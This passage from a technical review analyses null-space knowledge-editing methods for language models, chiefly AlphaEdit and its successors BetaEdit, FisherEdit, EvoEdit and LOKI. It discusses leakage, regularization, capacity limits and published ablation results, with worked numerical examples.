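The theorem does not cover Wδ or ΔPδ. Wδ is the change in output that the shifted key would cause with the original matrix. ΔPδ is the additional change due to the edits, which is zero only if δ also lies within the span of the preserved keys.

Leakage has the same effect even when the text mentions no edited subject. It slightly shifts the values at ordinary tokens, so the next layer receives shifted hidden states. These errors might add up across layers. For example, suppose each of five layers multiplies the error it receives by some factor and then adds an error of 1. The final error is 5 if the factor is 1, and about 13 if it is 1.5. Both factors are invented, and a real network could also dampen the error.

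BetaEdit measures leakage by multiplying the edited matrix by the original K0, so it captures the full change only in the first edited layer. In later layers, the measurement omits the effect of the keys having shifted because of edits to earlier layers.

A test by Fang and colleagues does include these effects. They recorded hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits, then compared the two sets using t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. With AlphaEdit the two sets of points nearly coincided, while other editors shifted the points visibly. The overlap measures in the appendix show the same pattern.

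This is encouraging, but it compares distributions of hidden states. If two prompts swapped hidden states, the distribution would look the same even though both prompts' states had changed. Measuring how far each prompt's hidden state moved at each layer would test more directly whether preservation holds throughout the network.

### Normalization after the feed-forward step

AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2 in the reproduction. One suspected cause is that Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state. In simplified form, the model divides the output by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

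Rescaling does no harm if m stays exactly the same, but in practice m is only approximately preserved. Without the learned factors, rescaling turns both (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) into about (0.85, 1.13). If leakage adds 0.01 to the first entry of each, the rescaled output moves by 0.002 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Rescaling can therefore amplify small leaks where a layer's raw outputs are short vectors.

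Rescaling also distorts the edit. If an update only makes m longer, the division cancels it and the hidden state doesn't change. AlphaEdit doesn't account for the rescaling when it sets the size of an update. If the learned factors make the rescaled output 20 times as long as m, the requested change is about 20 times too large, and a larger update can leak more.

This could indirectly explain why Gemma-2 both lost old facts and failed to learn new ones. The algebra shows that it is possible, but it is still a conjecture about Gemma-2. One test would be to adjust the desired change to the scale of m before solving for the update, and see whether the failure disappears.

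### Facts that ought to change

Even a perfect guarantee would preserve some values that should change. Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. The prompt "Landmarks in Seattle include" has its own key, at the word "Seattle". If that key is among the preserved ones and its value leads the model to name the Space Needle, the edited model will still list the tower as a Seattle landmark, even though it answers "Paris" when asked where the tower is.

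Some consequences of an edit need no new stored value. Suppose an edit places the Space Needle in France. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the Space Needle is?", the model might first retrieve France and then look up its capital. The second lookup can use the old value for France, so that value should be preserved. The guarantee causes a problem only where the model has stored the consequence as a separate fact.

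The evidence suggests that few consequences follow in practice. Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that combine an edited fact with at least one other:

| Model and method | Multi-step questions | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 3.35 | 6.13 |
| GPT-J, RECT | 3.77 | 7.61 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 5.03 | 9.14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 3.14 | 6.25 |
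| GPT-2 XL, RECT | 3.72 | 7.48 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 5.00 | 9.25 |

AlphaEdit scored highest in these results, which Fang and colleagues present as a strength, but it still failed on more than nine questions in ten. Since MEMIT and RECT did no better, the projection is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. The models are also old and fairly weak, and the table has no scores for questions about unedited facts, so some of the failures may come from a general inability to combine facts. Letting the model write out its reasoning nearly doubled the scores, as one would expect if a retrieved fact helps more once written down.

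On recent facts from Wikidata, AlphaEdit also outperformed RECT by more on edit success than on portability, which tests whether an edit carries over to related questions. AlphaEdit scored 96.1 on edit success, compared with 82.5 for RECT, and 57.3 on portability, compared with 51.3. Fang and colleagues excluded records with unusually long hidden states from this test because forcing such edits could destabilize the model.

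The usual specificity score doesn't detect this problem, because it covers only subjects whose old answers should stay. A model that changed only the edited value would lose no points, even if the new fact contradicted many of the answers it kept.

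## Does the projection or the regularization do the protecting?

AlphaEdit's guarantee is only approximate in practice, yet on some models the method has kept working through more edits than most other editors. Something other than the guarantee may therefore be protecting those models. AlphaEdit adds three things to the original MEMIT: the projector P, a ridge term of strength λ, and a penalty on changes to the values of previously edited keys. Comparing the two complete methods can't show which addition helps.

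The FisherEdit paper (Yang et al., October 2026) tested some of these parts separately and concluded that the ridge term matters far more than the projection. The BetaEdit paper (Liu et al.) found that the penalty on earlier edits is indispensable in long series of edits. But in results from November 2026, the projection did protect LLaMA-3 when it removed far more directions than it does by default in AlphaEdit.

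### The projector at its default threshold

Yang and colleagues first examined P and found that, on Llama-3-8B, its diagonal entries are close to 1 and its off-diagonal entries are negligible. P is therefore close to the identity matrix, as expected when so few directions exceed the default threshold τ. The projectors for the other models in the paper are similar.

This resemblance is weak evidence, because removing any 50 directions from 14,336 leaves diagonal entries that average 0.9965. P's effect depends on how much of the preserved keys lies along the removed directions. If those 50 directions had an eigenvalue of 1 and all the others 0.001, P would remove 0.35% of the directions but 78% of the keys' energy (their total squared length).

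Switching P off is a better test. Yang and colleagues ran AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B with and without P at the same ridge strength λ. Over most of the range of λ they tested, efficacy, generalization and specificity were almost the same in both cases. Without P, nothing in AlphaEdit's objective depends on the preserved keys. The Wikipedia statistics therefore seem to have contributed very little to these scores.

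The series had only about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, so each matrix received about ten updates. The comparison also covers only the editing scores, and the projection might help only in a longer series or on unrelated tasks.

Two other tables in the FisherEdit paper suggest that P does have a small effect. At λ = 0.001, AlphaEdit had a specificity of 74.95, while an ablation of FisherEdit that amounts to AlphaEdit without P had 72.22. Efficacy was identical and generalization nearly so. The gap of 2.7 points is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.3 in AlphaEdit's specificity across three random seeds, but the seeds were run at a different λ and each of the two scores comes from a single run. FisherEdit itself, which replaces the projection with a penalty weighted by each parameter's importance, reached 75.68. By these figures, the projection improves specificity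 over a plain ridge term by about four-fifths as much as the importance weights do.

Llama-3 may also be the model on which a default projector matters least. In the geometry-aware paper, Liu and colleagues counted how many directions hold a given share of the keys' energy, after subtracting the average key. They also compared AlphaEdit with a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits too. The last two columns give efficacy after 5,000 single CounterFact edits, counting only top answers:

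| Model | Directions holding 10% of the energy | Directions holding 30% | History-aware MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 21 | 375 | 87.1 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 95 | 60.9 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 1 | 9 | 71.5 | 95.7 |

AlphaEdit did better than history-aware MEMIT on the two models whose energy is most concentrated and did worse on LLaMA-3. This is consistent with the idea that removing a few directions protects more when those directions hold more of the energy. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the methods also differ in their ridge term and in MEMIT's penalty on preserved values. Running the on-off comparison on GPT-J would test the idea directly.

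### What the ridge term prevents

Yang and colleagues then kept P fixed and varied λ. At 0.00001, all three editing scores on Llama-3-8B collapsed because the norm of each batch's update grew by many orders of magnitude over the series. At 0.0001, the norm no longer grew steadily but had large spikes, and from 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded. At 10, the scores largely recovered. Since P was present throughout, the default projection can't prevent unstable updates by itself.

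A small example shows how such updates arise. Suppose an earlier edit has the key (1, 0), and a new edit should raise the value of the key (1, 0.1) by 1. Both keys lie entirely in the null space, so P leaves them as they are. AlphaEdit then has to change one value without changing the other, and the two keys differ only in their small second entry:

| λ | Length of the update | Rise in the new value | Shift in the earlier value |
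|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 9.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

With almost no ridge term, AlphaEdit writes the new fact and protects the old one, but its update is about 30 times as large as at λ = 1. That update would change the output for any other key with a large second entry by nearly ten times that entry. As edits accumulate, a new key is more likely to resemble some combination of earlier keys, so the penalty on disturbing earlier edits can produce large updates.

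The ridge term limits the size of each update. AlphaEdit's formula implies that the norm of an update is at most 1/(2√λ) times the norm of the residual R, so raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 lowers the limit from 158 times the residual norm to 0.16 times. The limit applies to each update separately, so the sum of many updates can exceed it.

These results don't mean that more regularization always protects more knowledge. In a separate comparison, λ made little difference on Llama-3 across a thousandfold range:

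| λ | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
| 0.1 | 99.79 | 91.44 | 74.17 |
| 0.01 | 99.79 | 91.18 | 74.56 |
| 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |

Specificity was slightly higher with the weaker ridge terms, the opposite of what we would expect if λ directly controlled how well neighbouring facts are preserved. Olmo-3 also showed almost no change. On Qwen2.5, specificity stayed near 66 as λ was lowered to 0.01, then fell to 62.6 at 0.001. The ridge term seems mainly to prevent runaway updates, and raising λ beyond the level needed for that brought no clear benefit in these tests.

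### Why a ridge strength of 10 works

The geometry-aware paper explains why a default of 10, the value it attributes to AlphaEdit, is reasonable. Liu and colleagues define the "editability" of a key k under AlphaEdit as

E = ‖Pk‖² / λ

In these terms, the share of the residual that AlphaEdit writes for a single edit is E/(1 + E).

They then fixed E at 1.25 for every edit and used the definition to calculate the λ each edit would need. The average λ over 10,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA-3 was about 10. With a default λ of 10, a typical edit therefore writes roughly 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of its residual in one layer.

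If λ = 10 corresponds to an editability of 1.25, ‖Pk‖² averages about 12.5, so a typical projected key has a length of about 3.5. AlphaEdit would then write about 93% of the residual at λ = 1, the value in the original formula, and almost all of it at λ = 0.001. This small difference is consistent with the flat scores in the FisherEdit comparison.

The editability of 1.25 is a choice, and 12.5 would have accounted for a default of 1 equally well. But 1.25 also gives roughly the usual settings for MEMIT and EMMET, which makes the analysis more persuasive. MEMIT's covariance weight of 15,000 looks very different from AlphaEdit's weight of 10 only because it multiplies the key statistics instead of the identity matrix.

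But the analysis covers how much of one edit takes hold, not how many edits a model can undergo before it collapses. In the same paper, AlphaEdit with its fixed default λ had collapsed on LLaMA-3 by 2,000 single CounterFact edits. Choosing λ separately for each edit delayed the collapse to about 5,000.

### What happens when the projector removes more

Lowering τ strengthens the default projector, since P then removes more directions. When Yang and colleagues lowered it on Llama-3-8B, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply. They conclude that the removed directions also carry information the edits need.

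The rise in specificity shows that a projection can protect neighbouring facts if it removes enough. Part of the loss in efficacy may come from the ridge term. Removing directions shortens Pk, so the edit writes less of each fact if λ stays fixed. If ‖Pk‖² fell from 12.5 to 1 at λ = 1, the written share would fall from 93% to 50%. Lowering λ along with τ would show how much of the lost efficacy can be recovered.

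A result in the geometry-aware paper is harder to reconcile with the view that the projector contributes little. Liu and colleagues replaced AlphaEdit's projector with one that removes the directions holding most of the keys' energy. At 85% of the energy, the paper's example setting, the new projector removes about 6,000 to 9,100 of LLaMA-3's 14,336 directions. They kept the ridge strength at 10 and retained the penalty on earlier edits. After 10,000 single CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA-3 rose from 0 to 77.8, and its specificity from 0 to 10.1. On GPT-J, where the original projector already worked, efficacy rose only from 83.7 to 85.4.

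On LLaMA-3, a stronger projector helped AlphaEdit more than choosing λ separately for each edit. Smaller updates could explain this, since a projector that shortens every key also reduces how much AlphaEdit writes at a given λ. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions would show whether the choice of directions matters.

The two papers may disagree because they tested different numbers of updates. After ten batched updates, the default method still worked well, so a stronger projection mostly reduced efficacy. After 10,000 separate updates, the default method had collapsed, so a method that writes each fact less completely can still perform better.

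### The penalty on earlier edits

Penalizing changes to earlier edits naturally helps the model remember them. Liu and colleagues observed that it also protects general ability, which is less obvious, and their BetaEdit paper offers a theorem to explain why. The theorem compares two versions of MEMIT that each write one fact per step. The history-aware version includes the term KpKpᵀ for earlier edits in the matrix it inverts, and the other version leaves it out. The theorem states that after two or more edits, the summed update of the history-aware version has a smaller norm. It again assumes that updates never conflict, so no inner product is negative.

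The proof idea rests on how norms add up, where Δₜ is the update of edit t:

‖ΣΔₜ‖² = Σ‖Δₜ‖² + 2Σ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩

The second sum on the right covers every pair of updates and grows when they point in similar directions. Adding the earlier keys to the inverse penalizes changes along those keys, so each new update points less in the direction of the earlier ones. This reduces the inner products and therefore the norm of the total.

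This argument covers the overlap between updates but not their individual lengths. The two similar keys from the ridge example show the gap. Suppose the first edit has the key (1, 0), the second has the key (1, 0.1), both residuals are 1, and μK0K0ᵀ is 0.01 times the identity matrix:

| | First update | Second update | Inner product | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | (0.99, 0) | (0.98, 0.10) | 0.97 | 1.97 |
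| With history | (0.99, 0) | (0.33, 3.34) | 0.33 | 3.60 |

The inner product shrinks, as claimed in the proof sketch, and neither pair of updates conflicts. But the second update becomes so much longer that the total grows. The theorem therefore needs another condition, for example that the keys of different edits don't overlap too much.

In practice that condition may often hold. Liu and colleagues tracked the summed update over 2,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA-3. It stayed smaller with the history penalty throughout, and the gap widened as edits accumulated. They also tested whether three other ways of restraining MEMIT could do the same:

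- Doubling the covariance weight μ from 15,000 to 30,000 makes each update smaller.
- Replacing the earlier keys with keys from randomly selected edits adds a similar amount of regularization, but in unrelated directions.
- RECT trims each update.

All three slowed the growth somewhat, but the edits worked noticeably less well. The random keys are the most useful control because they suggest that the history penalty helps by protecting particular directions, not only by adding regularization.

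The doubled μ is a weaker control because it tests only one higher value. In the geometry-aware paper, even history-aware MEMIT collapsed on LLaMA-3 at every μ from 5,000 to 20,000 over 10,000 single CounterFact edits. At a μ of 50,000 it did not collapse, and its efficacy was about 40. So the history penalty isn't always enough to prevent collapse, and much stronger regularization can help.

The clearest evidence that the penalty is necessary comes from removing it. Liu and colleagues ran BetaEdit, which also has a projector, a ridge term and a penalty on leakage, without and with history protection. Each cell gives the score without and then with it:

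| Model | Efficacy, 300 edits | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | MMLU, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 79.7 → 96.8 | 0 → 95.6 | 10.0 → 59.8 |
| GPT-J | 96.0 → 98.8 | 0 → 98.0 | 10.0 → 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.4 → 98.0 | 0 → 97.1 | 10.0 → 62.4 |

Without history protection, all three models had collapsed by 2,000 single edits, despite everything else BetaEdit does to preserve knowledge. Removing it could do less harm over a series of batched edits, because the formula already balances the facts within each batch.

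The benefit also depends on which token the editor takes its keys from. When Liu and colleagues used the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject, history protection raised LLaMA-3's efficacy after 300 edits to only 54.7. By 2,000 edits, all three models had collapsed with or without history protection. The prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", so many edits have similar keys. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to interference between edits and expect similar trouble when several edits concern the same subject. Long updates may contribute, since similar keys require them in the history-aware version, as in the two-key example.

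### Can AlphaEdit's own gains be credited to the projection?

Part of the evidence for the projection comes from the AlphaEdit paper, which reports that adding it to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT greatly improved all three on average. In the abstract, Fang and colleagues attribute an average gain of 36.7% to a single line of code "for projection solely", but in the introduction they give the same figure as AlphaEdit's advantage over the best-performing baselines, which is a different comparison.

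These gains may not come from the projection P alone, because the closed forms of MEMIT and AlphaEdit also differ in the ridge term. If MEMIT also ran without its history term, as its early collapse on LLaMA-3 suggests, then a comparison of the complete methods changes the projection, the ridge term and the history term at once.

The plug-in results are better evidence if the extra line only multiplied each editor's finished update by P, because the versions with and without that line would then have had the same ridge and history terms, if any. Even so, a gain for an editor that lacks those terms doesn't contradict the FisherEdit result. Removing the few strongest directions from every update may help an editor with no other restraint, even though the same projection adds little once a ridge term and a history penalty are in place.

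### A test of all the combinations

All three critiques come from papers that propose a competing editor, and each paper's diagnosis supports its own design. FisherEdit replaces the projection with weighted regularization, BetaEdit adds a leakage penalty and stronger protection for earlier edits, and the geometry-aware method adjusts both the protected directions and the regularization. The BetaEdit and geometry-aware papers share three authors, so they aren't independent of each other. Fang and colleagues had a similar interest in crediting the projection.

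Most of the published ablations start from a working method and remove or change one part. They can't show whether one part makes up for the absence of another. A factorial test would, by running AlphaEdit with every combination of its three additions:

| Version | Projector | Ridge term | History penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
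| 5 | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | No |

"No ridge term" would mean a tiny λ in practice, such as 0.00001, because the matrix may otherwise have no inverse. With the ridge term, λ should be tuned separately for each version, since switching P on or off changes the length of the keys. If versions 1 and 2 performed equally well but version 7 outlasted version 8, the projection would substitute for the other terms. If version 1 outlasted version 2 in long series, the projection would add protection beyond what the other terms provide.

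The test should include GPT-J as well as LLaMA-3, and single edits as well as batches. Editing should continue until the models fail, with general ability measured throughout. Two more projectors would help separate the effect of direction from that of size: one that removes most of the keys' energy, and one that removes the same number of random directions.

Writing 10,000 facts in batches of 100 takes about 5.4 hours on one graphics card at the speed Yang and colleagues measured for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B. Running all eight versions would take about 44 hours, not counting tuning and evaluation.

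## Which changes to the constraints extend the limit, and at what cost?

The default projector in AlphaEdit removes few directions and doesn't account for earlier edits. An obvious repair is to make it remove more, but this leaves fewer directions for later edits because a matrix has a fixed number of them.

### How many keys can one matrix protect?

Suppose the projector leaves d₀ directions free before editing starts, and an editor then adds each edited key to the set of keys it protects exactly. Each new key uses up one free direction if the new keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others and the directions already removed. After n such edits, d₀ − n directions remain free.

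Keys in LLaMA-3 8B have 14,336 entries, so one matrix can't exactly protect more than 14,336 independent keys, including the preserved ones. With AlphaEdit's default projector, which removes a few dozen directions at the start, the limit would be a little lower. At that limit, the projector P is the zero matrix and the editor can't write anything more.

Editing gets harder well before that. If keys were spread evenly over all directions, the projection would leave about 30% of a new key's squared length after 10,000 protected edits. Fitting the new edit exactly would then require an update 1.8 times as long as at the start. Real keys share directions, so less of a new key would probably remain.

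Writing different facts to different layers would raise the limit, but spreading every edit over five layers doesn't, because each edit then adds a key that must be protected in all five.

A soft penalty has no such stopping point, but it allows errors in both the edited and the preserved values. Suppose keys have two entries, and an editor should raise the value of (0.6, 0.8) by 1 while leaving those of (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. No update can do this exactly, because the first key is a weighted sum of the other two. If all three squared errors count equally, the best update is (0.3, 0.4), which raises the value of the first key by only 0.5 and those of the other two by 0.3 and 0.4.

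### Adding earlier edits to the projection

BetaEdit, the variant of AlphaEdit from the 10,000-edit comparison, combines a soft penalty with a projector that grows. It addresses both the leakage through the approximate null space and the missing protection for earlier edits. In the notation used for AlphaEdit, it minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K1 − V1‖² + μ‖ΔPK0‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

The second term is MEMIT's penalty on changes to preserved values, which AlphaEdit had dropped. The solution is

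RK1ᵀP((K1K1ᵀ + μK0K0ᵀ + KpKpᵀ)P + λI)⁻¹

Within the directions that P allows, the editor now prefers those that preserved keys use least. Take the earlier example of leakage, in which a new key (1, 1) lies on two axes with eigenvalues of 0.015 and 0.0001. With λ at 10, the value in the BetaEdit paper, the covariance weight μ has this effect:

| μ | Share of the new value's rise that comes from the emptier axis | Share of the residual written |
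|---|---|---|
| 0, as in AlphaEdit | 50% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 9% |

Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made 5,000 single CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 with different values of μ. With μ at 0 or 10, efficacy and specificity both fell to nearly zero. At 10,000, specificity was high but fewer edits succeeded. The penalty also applies only to each new update, so it doesn't undo leakage from earlier ones.

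The second change is to rebuild the projector P every 1,000 edits. BetaEdit decomposes μK0K0ᵀ + KpKpᵀ and builds the new P from the directions with eigenvalues below 0.02. Most facts written before the last refresh then have hard protection, while newer ones have only the soft penalty. If the code follows this formula, μ also affects the projector. With μ at 500, a cutoff of 0.02 on the combined matrix corresponds to 0.00004 on K0K0ᵀ, so BetaEdit would exclude many more directions from updates than AlphaEdit does, starting with the first edit.

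Without the refresh, LLaMA-3 had collapsed by 5,000 edits on both CounterFact and ZsRE. The refresh mattered much less on GPT-J, where CounterFact efficacy after 10,000 edits was 86.0 with it and 81.4 without it. Liu and colleagues also added the refreshed projector to MEMIT, PMET and EMMET, and all three got through 10,000 edits on both models without corrupting them. That the refresh worked in four editors with different objectives is good evidence that it is useful.

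In the same paper, history-aware MEMIT still worked well on LLaMA-3 on both datasets after 5,000 edits, even though it has no projector. BetaEdit without the refresh scored zero, despite having both a projector and a ridge term. MEMIT's larger covariance weight may be the reason. It is usually 15,000, while BetaEdit was already over-constrained at 10,000 and presumably ran with less. If the weight is the reason, a larger μ might also produce part of the refresh's gain on LLaMA-3.

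The wait of 1,000 edits between refreshes is a compromise to save computing time. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló et al., 2026) reports that building AlphaEdit's projector for LLaMA-3 took 60 to 72 seconds per layer on an A100 GPU. At that speed, refreshing five layers nine times takes less than an hour, while refreshing them after every one of 10,000 edits would take 35 to 42 days.

EvoEdit avoids this cost by updating the old projector instead of rebuilding it. After each batch, it takes these steps:

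1. Project the batch's keys with the current P. What remains is the part of those keys that P doesn't protect yet.
2. Decompose this small matrix, and collect the output directions with singular values above a threshold as the columns of Q.
3. Replace P with P − QQᵀ.

The next update is R(K1ᵀPK1 + I)⁻¹K1ᵀP. It has a ridge term of strength 1 but no penalty on earlier edits, because the projector already blocks changes to their values. The matrix to invert has one row per fact in the batch, so for a batch of 100 it is 100 × 100 instead of 14,336 × 14,336.

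Lyu and colleagues prove that, without a threshold, P removes exactly the span of the preserved keys and all earlier edited keys. With a threshold, they bound the difference between the removed directions and that span. The exact version of EvoEdit, like an exact AlphaEdit, might leave no room for edits, so in practice EvoEdit starts from an approximate null space and does not penalize leakage through it. It therefore repairs the protection of earlier edits but not the weak protection of the preserved keys.

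EvoEdit's computation grows with the number of directions removed, because it stores them instead of the full projector. By the leading terms of the paper's formula for operation count, a batch of 100 edits after 10,000 protected edits still needs about 200 times fewer operations than one full inversion. Lyu and colleagues report speedups of up to 3.5 times over existing methods. The gain in total time is much smaller than the reduction in operations, probably because EvoEdit, like existing methods, has to find each target value by gradient descent. They also report substantially better stability and retention at up to 10,000 edits.

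Hard protection makes it difficult to edit the same fact twice. CounterFact and ZsRE hardly test this, because each of their edits usually has its own subject. Suppose a company changes its chief executive twice, and an editor records both changes with practically the same key. Once EvoEdit protects the first edit, Pk is close to zero for the second, and the update nearly vanishes. AlphaEdit, with its soft penalty, would still write up to half of the change in each layer. BetaEdit has the same problem as EvoEdit once a refresh has covered the first edit. An editor for facts that keep changing would need a way to release old keys, which neither EvoEdit's nor BetaEdit's formula has.

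### Using the weights in place of preserved keys

LOKI (Layer-Adaptive Orthogonal Knowledge Insertion) builds its projector from the directions that the weight matrix W maps to zero, so it doesn't need a sample of preserved text. Each layer of LLaMA-3 has at least 10,240 such directions, and finding them doesn't require a threshold.

The method also drops the target value v\*. For each fact, it picks a few layers, three in the ZsRE experiments, and runs gradient descent on their output matrices so that the model gives the new answer. Every gradient step passes through the projector, so the final update satisfies

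WΔᵀ = 0, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ η

where η is a fixed limit on the size of the update. To choose the layers, LOKI uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. It looks for layers whose keys depend strongly on the final layer's output and weakly on the input text.

The argument for this projector is based on how training changes a weight matrix W. Each gradient step adds terms of the form gkᵀ, where k is a key and g is the gradient at the output. If W started near zero, it is a sum of such terms, so it maps to zero any direction orthogonal to every training key. Eskandar and colleagues conclude that the null space of the keys lies inside the null space of W.

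This holds for the finished model's keys only if they are close to the keys that occurred during training, which the paper calls a strong assumption. The proof also requires plain gradient descent and a starting matrix close to zero. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each entry of a step separately and so breaks the gkᵀ form.

Even if all of this held, the inclusion would show only that W ignores every safe direction, and W may ignore unsafe ones too. In the earlier example with W = (2, 0), the update (0, 1) satisfies LOKI's constraint but changes the value of the key (1, 5) from 2 to 7. If the keys span the whole space, the only safe update is zero, so the theorem does not identify which of the 10,240 directions to use.

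LOKI also never runs out of free directions, because W has only 4,096 rows no matter how many edits it receives. This doesn't get around the capacity limit. A projector that always leaves 10,240 directions free removes at most 4,096, so it can't exactly protect more than 4,096 independent keys.

Eskandar and colleagues computed a distance between subspaces for layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA-3. The null space of W was 2.4 to 3.2 away from AlphaEdit's null space, while random subspaces were 3.7 to 5.0 away. This result is more encouraging than the theorem because it shows that the weights carry some information about which directions the keys use.

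LOKI uses only part of W's null space, 1,000 directions on ZsRE and up to 3,000 on longer texts, because smaller subspaces interfered less. All of these directions have a singular value of zero, so their order has no meaning and taking the first 1,000 is arbitrary. It is therefore unclear whether the null space matters or only the small number of directions. The natural control would be a projector onto 1,000 random directions from the whole space, which the ablation doesn't include.

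These are the ablation results after 1,000 single ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3. The last column is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model still gave its original answer:

| Version | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LOKI | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Without the projection | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Without layer selection | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The projection mainly preserves answers to unrelated questions, while the choice of layers mainly helps edits carry over to paraphrased questions. LOKI's layer selection strongly favored later layers than the ones AlphaEdit edits.

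AlphaEdit averaged 0.76 on the same three scores, compared with 0.89 for LOKI. When Eskandar and colleagues used AlphaEdit on the layers chosen by LOKI, keeping AlphaEdit's own projector, its average rose to 0.84. The choice of layers can therefore account for more than half of the gap. The researchers also tuned LOKI's settings on LLaMA-3, while most of the competing methods ran with published settings.

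The difference was much larger in an experiment with long texts, where each edit replaced a false sentence in a generated biography with a correct one from Wikipedia. After 600 of these edits to LLaMA-3, the perplexity of the corrected sentences was 1.14 with LOKI and about 9,000 with AlphaEdit (a perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty). AlphaEdit also left only 5% of unrelated outputs unchanged, against 85% for LOKI. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit had a perplexity of 64 and preserved unrelated outputs as well as LOKI did. LOKI's longest series had 1,000 edits, so these experiments don't show whether LOKI still works after as many edits as it takes for AlphaEdit to fail on short facts.

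### Protecting predictions instead of values

The methods so far are designed to keep a matrix's outputs unchanged, but some changes in those outputs hardly affect the model's predictions. CrispEdit and FisherEdit start from the loss, which measures those predictions directly.

CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues introduced in 2026, is still a projection method. According to Yang and colleagues, it estimates the curvature of the loss with K-FAC and confines edits to directions where the curvature is below a cutoff. A small step in a low-curvature direction barely changes the loss.

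K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) estimates the curvature of a weight change as a product of two numbers. One measures how strongly keys use the input direction, and the other how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. AlphaEdit considers only the first. With a cutoff of 0.01, for example, the two methods would disagree about these changes:

| Use of the input direction | Sensitivity to the output direction | Product | AlphaEdit | Curvature projection |
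|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Forbids | Allows |
| 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 | Allows | Forbids |

CrispEdit addresses the gap between preserving one matrix's values and preserving the model's behavior, but it keeps the hard cutoff, so edits along directions just below it can still change that behavior. Its curvature estimate is also reliable only near the weights where it was computed, and a long series of edits moves the weights far from there. Yang and colleagues do not include CrispEdit among the twelve methods they compare with their own.

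FisherEdit has no projector. It puts a separate price on every entry of the update:

‖ΔK1 − R‖² + ‖ΔKp‖² + λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²

Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ. Yang and colleagues compute these values once, from 1,000 MMLU questions. If every Fᵢⱼ were 1, the last term would be an ordinary ridge term. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a long-used method in continual learning, applies the same idea. It works because, for a small update, the change in the model's predictions is roughly a quadratic function of the weight changes, and the F values estimate the diagonal coefficients of that function.

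Keeping only the diagonal loses the interactions between weights. For the key (1, 1), the update (0.1, −0.1) leaves the value unchanged, while (0.1, 0.1) shifts it by 0.2. If both weights have the same F, FisherEdit penalizes the two updates equally. MEMIT's penalty can differ between them, because K0K0ᵀ captures which key entries tend to occur together. FisherEdit therefore loses some information about the keys in exchange for information about the rest of the network.

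It also assumes that a weight's importance stays the same while the model changes. Yang and colleagues checked this by recomputing F after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3. The rank correlation between old and new values was between 0.86 and 0.90 in the edited layers, and updating F after every batch slightly lowered the scores. The assumption therefore seems fine for about 1,000 edits.

The gains over AlphaEdit are modest once both methods have a good ridge strength. Each score is the average of efficacy, generalization and specificity on CounterFact, using AlphaEdit's best setting out of four:

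| Model | AlphaEdit | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 88.54 | 88.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.32 | 79.21 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 83.10 | 84.08 |

On Llama-3, the difference is about as large as the variation between random seeds. The tests of general ability give a stronger reason to prefer FisherEdit. Llama-3's scores stayed stable on six tasks with FisherEdit, while AlphaEdit noticeably lowered them on programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). But AlphaEdit also works well over series of edits this short, so the results don't show which method would fail first.

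Longer series of edits would also require more computation in FisherEdit. AlphaEdit needs one inverse for the whole matrix, but in FisherEdit every row of W has its own weights F and needs its own solution. Yang and colleagues keep the computation manageable by working with matrices whose size is the number of edited keys, old and new. By their formula, the solution at 10,000 edits takes about 160 times as many operations as at 1,000. Grouping or compressing old keys could avoid this growth, but that would be a different method.

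### Fitting the strength of protection to each edit

GEDIT, the geometry-aware editor, changes both parts of AlphaEdit. It uses the stronger projector described earlier, which removes the directions holding a chosen share of the keys' energy. It then sets the regularization separately for each edit. Let M be a matrix whose columns span the remaining directions. For a single batch, the update is

RK1ᵀM(Mᵀ(K1K1ᵀ + μD)M)⁻¹Mᵀ

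The matrix D combines the average key with the leftover variation in each key entry, so the penalty varies by direction. In a series of edits, the editor also penalizes changes to keys from earlier edits.

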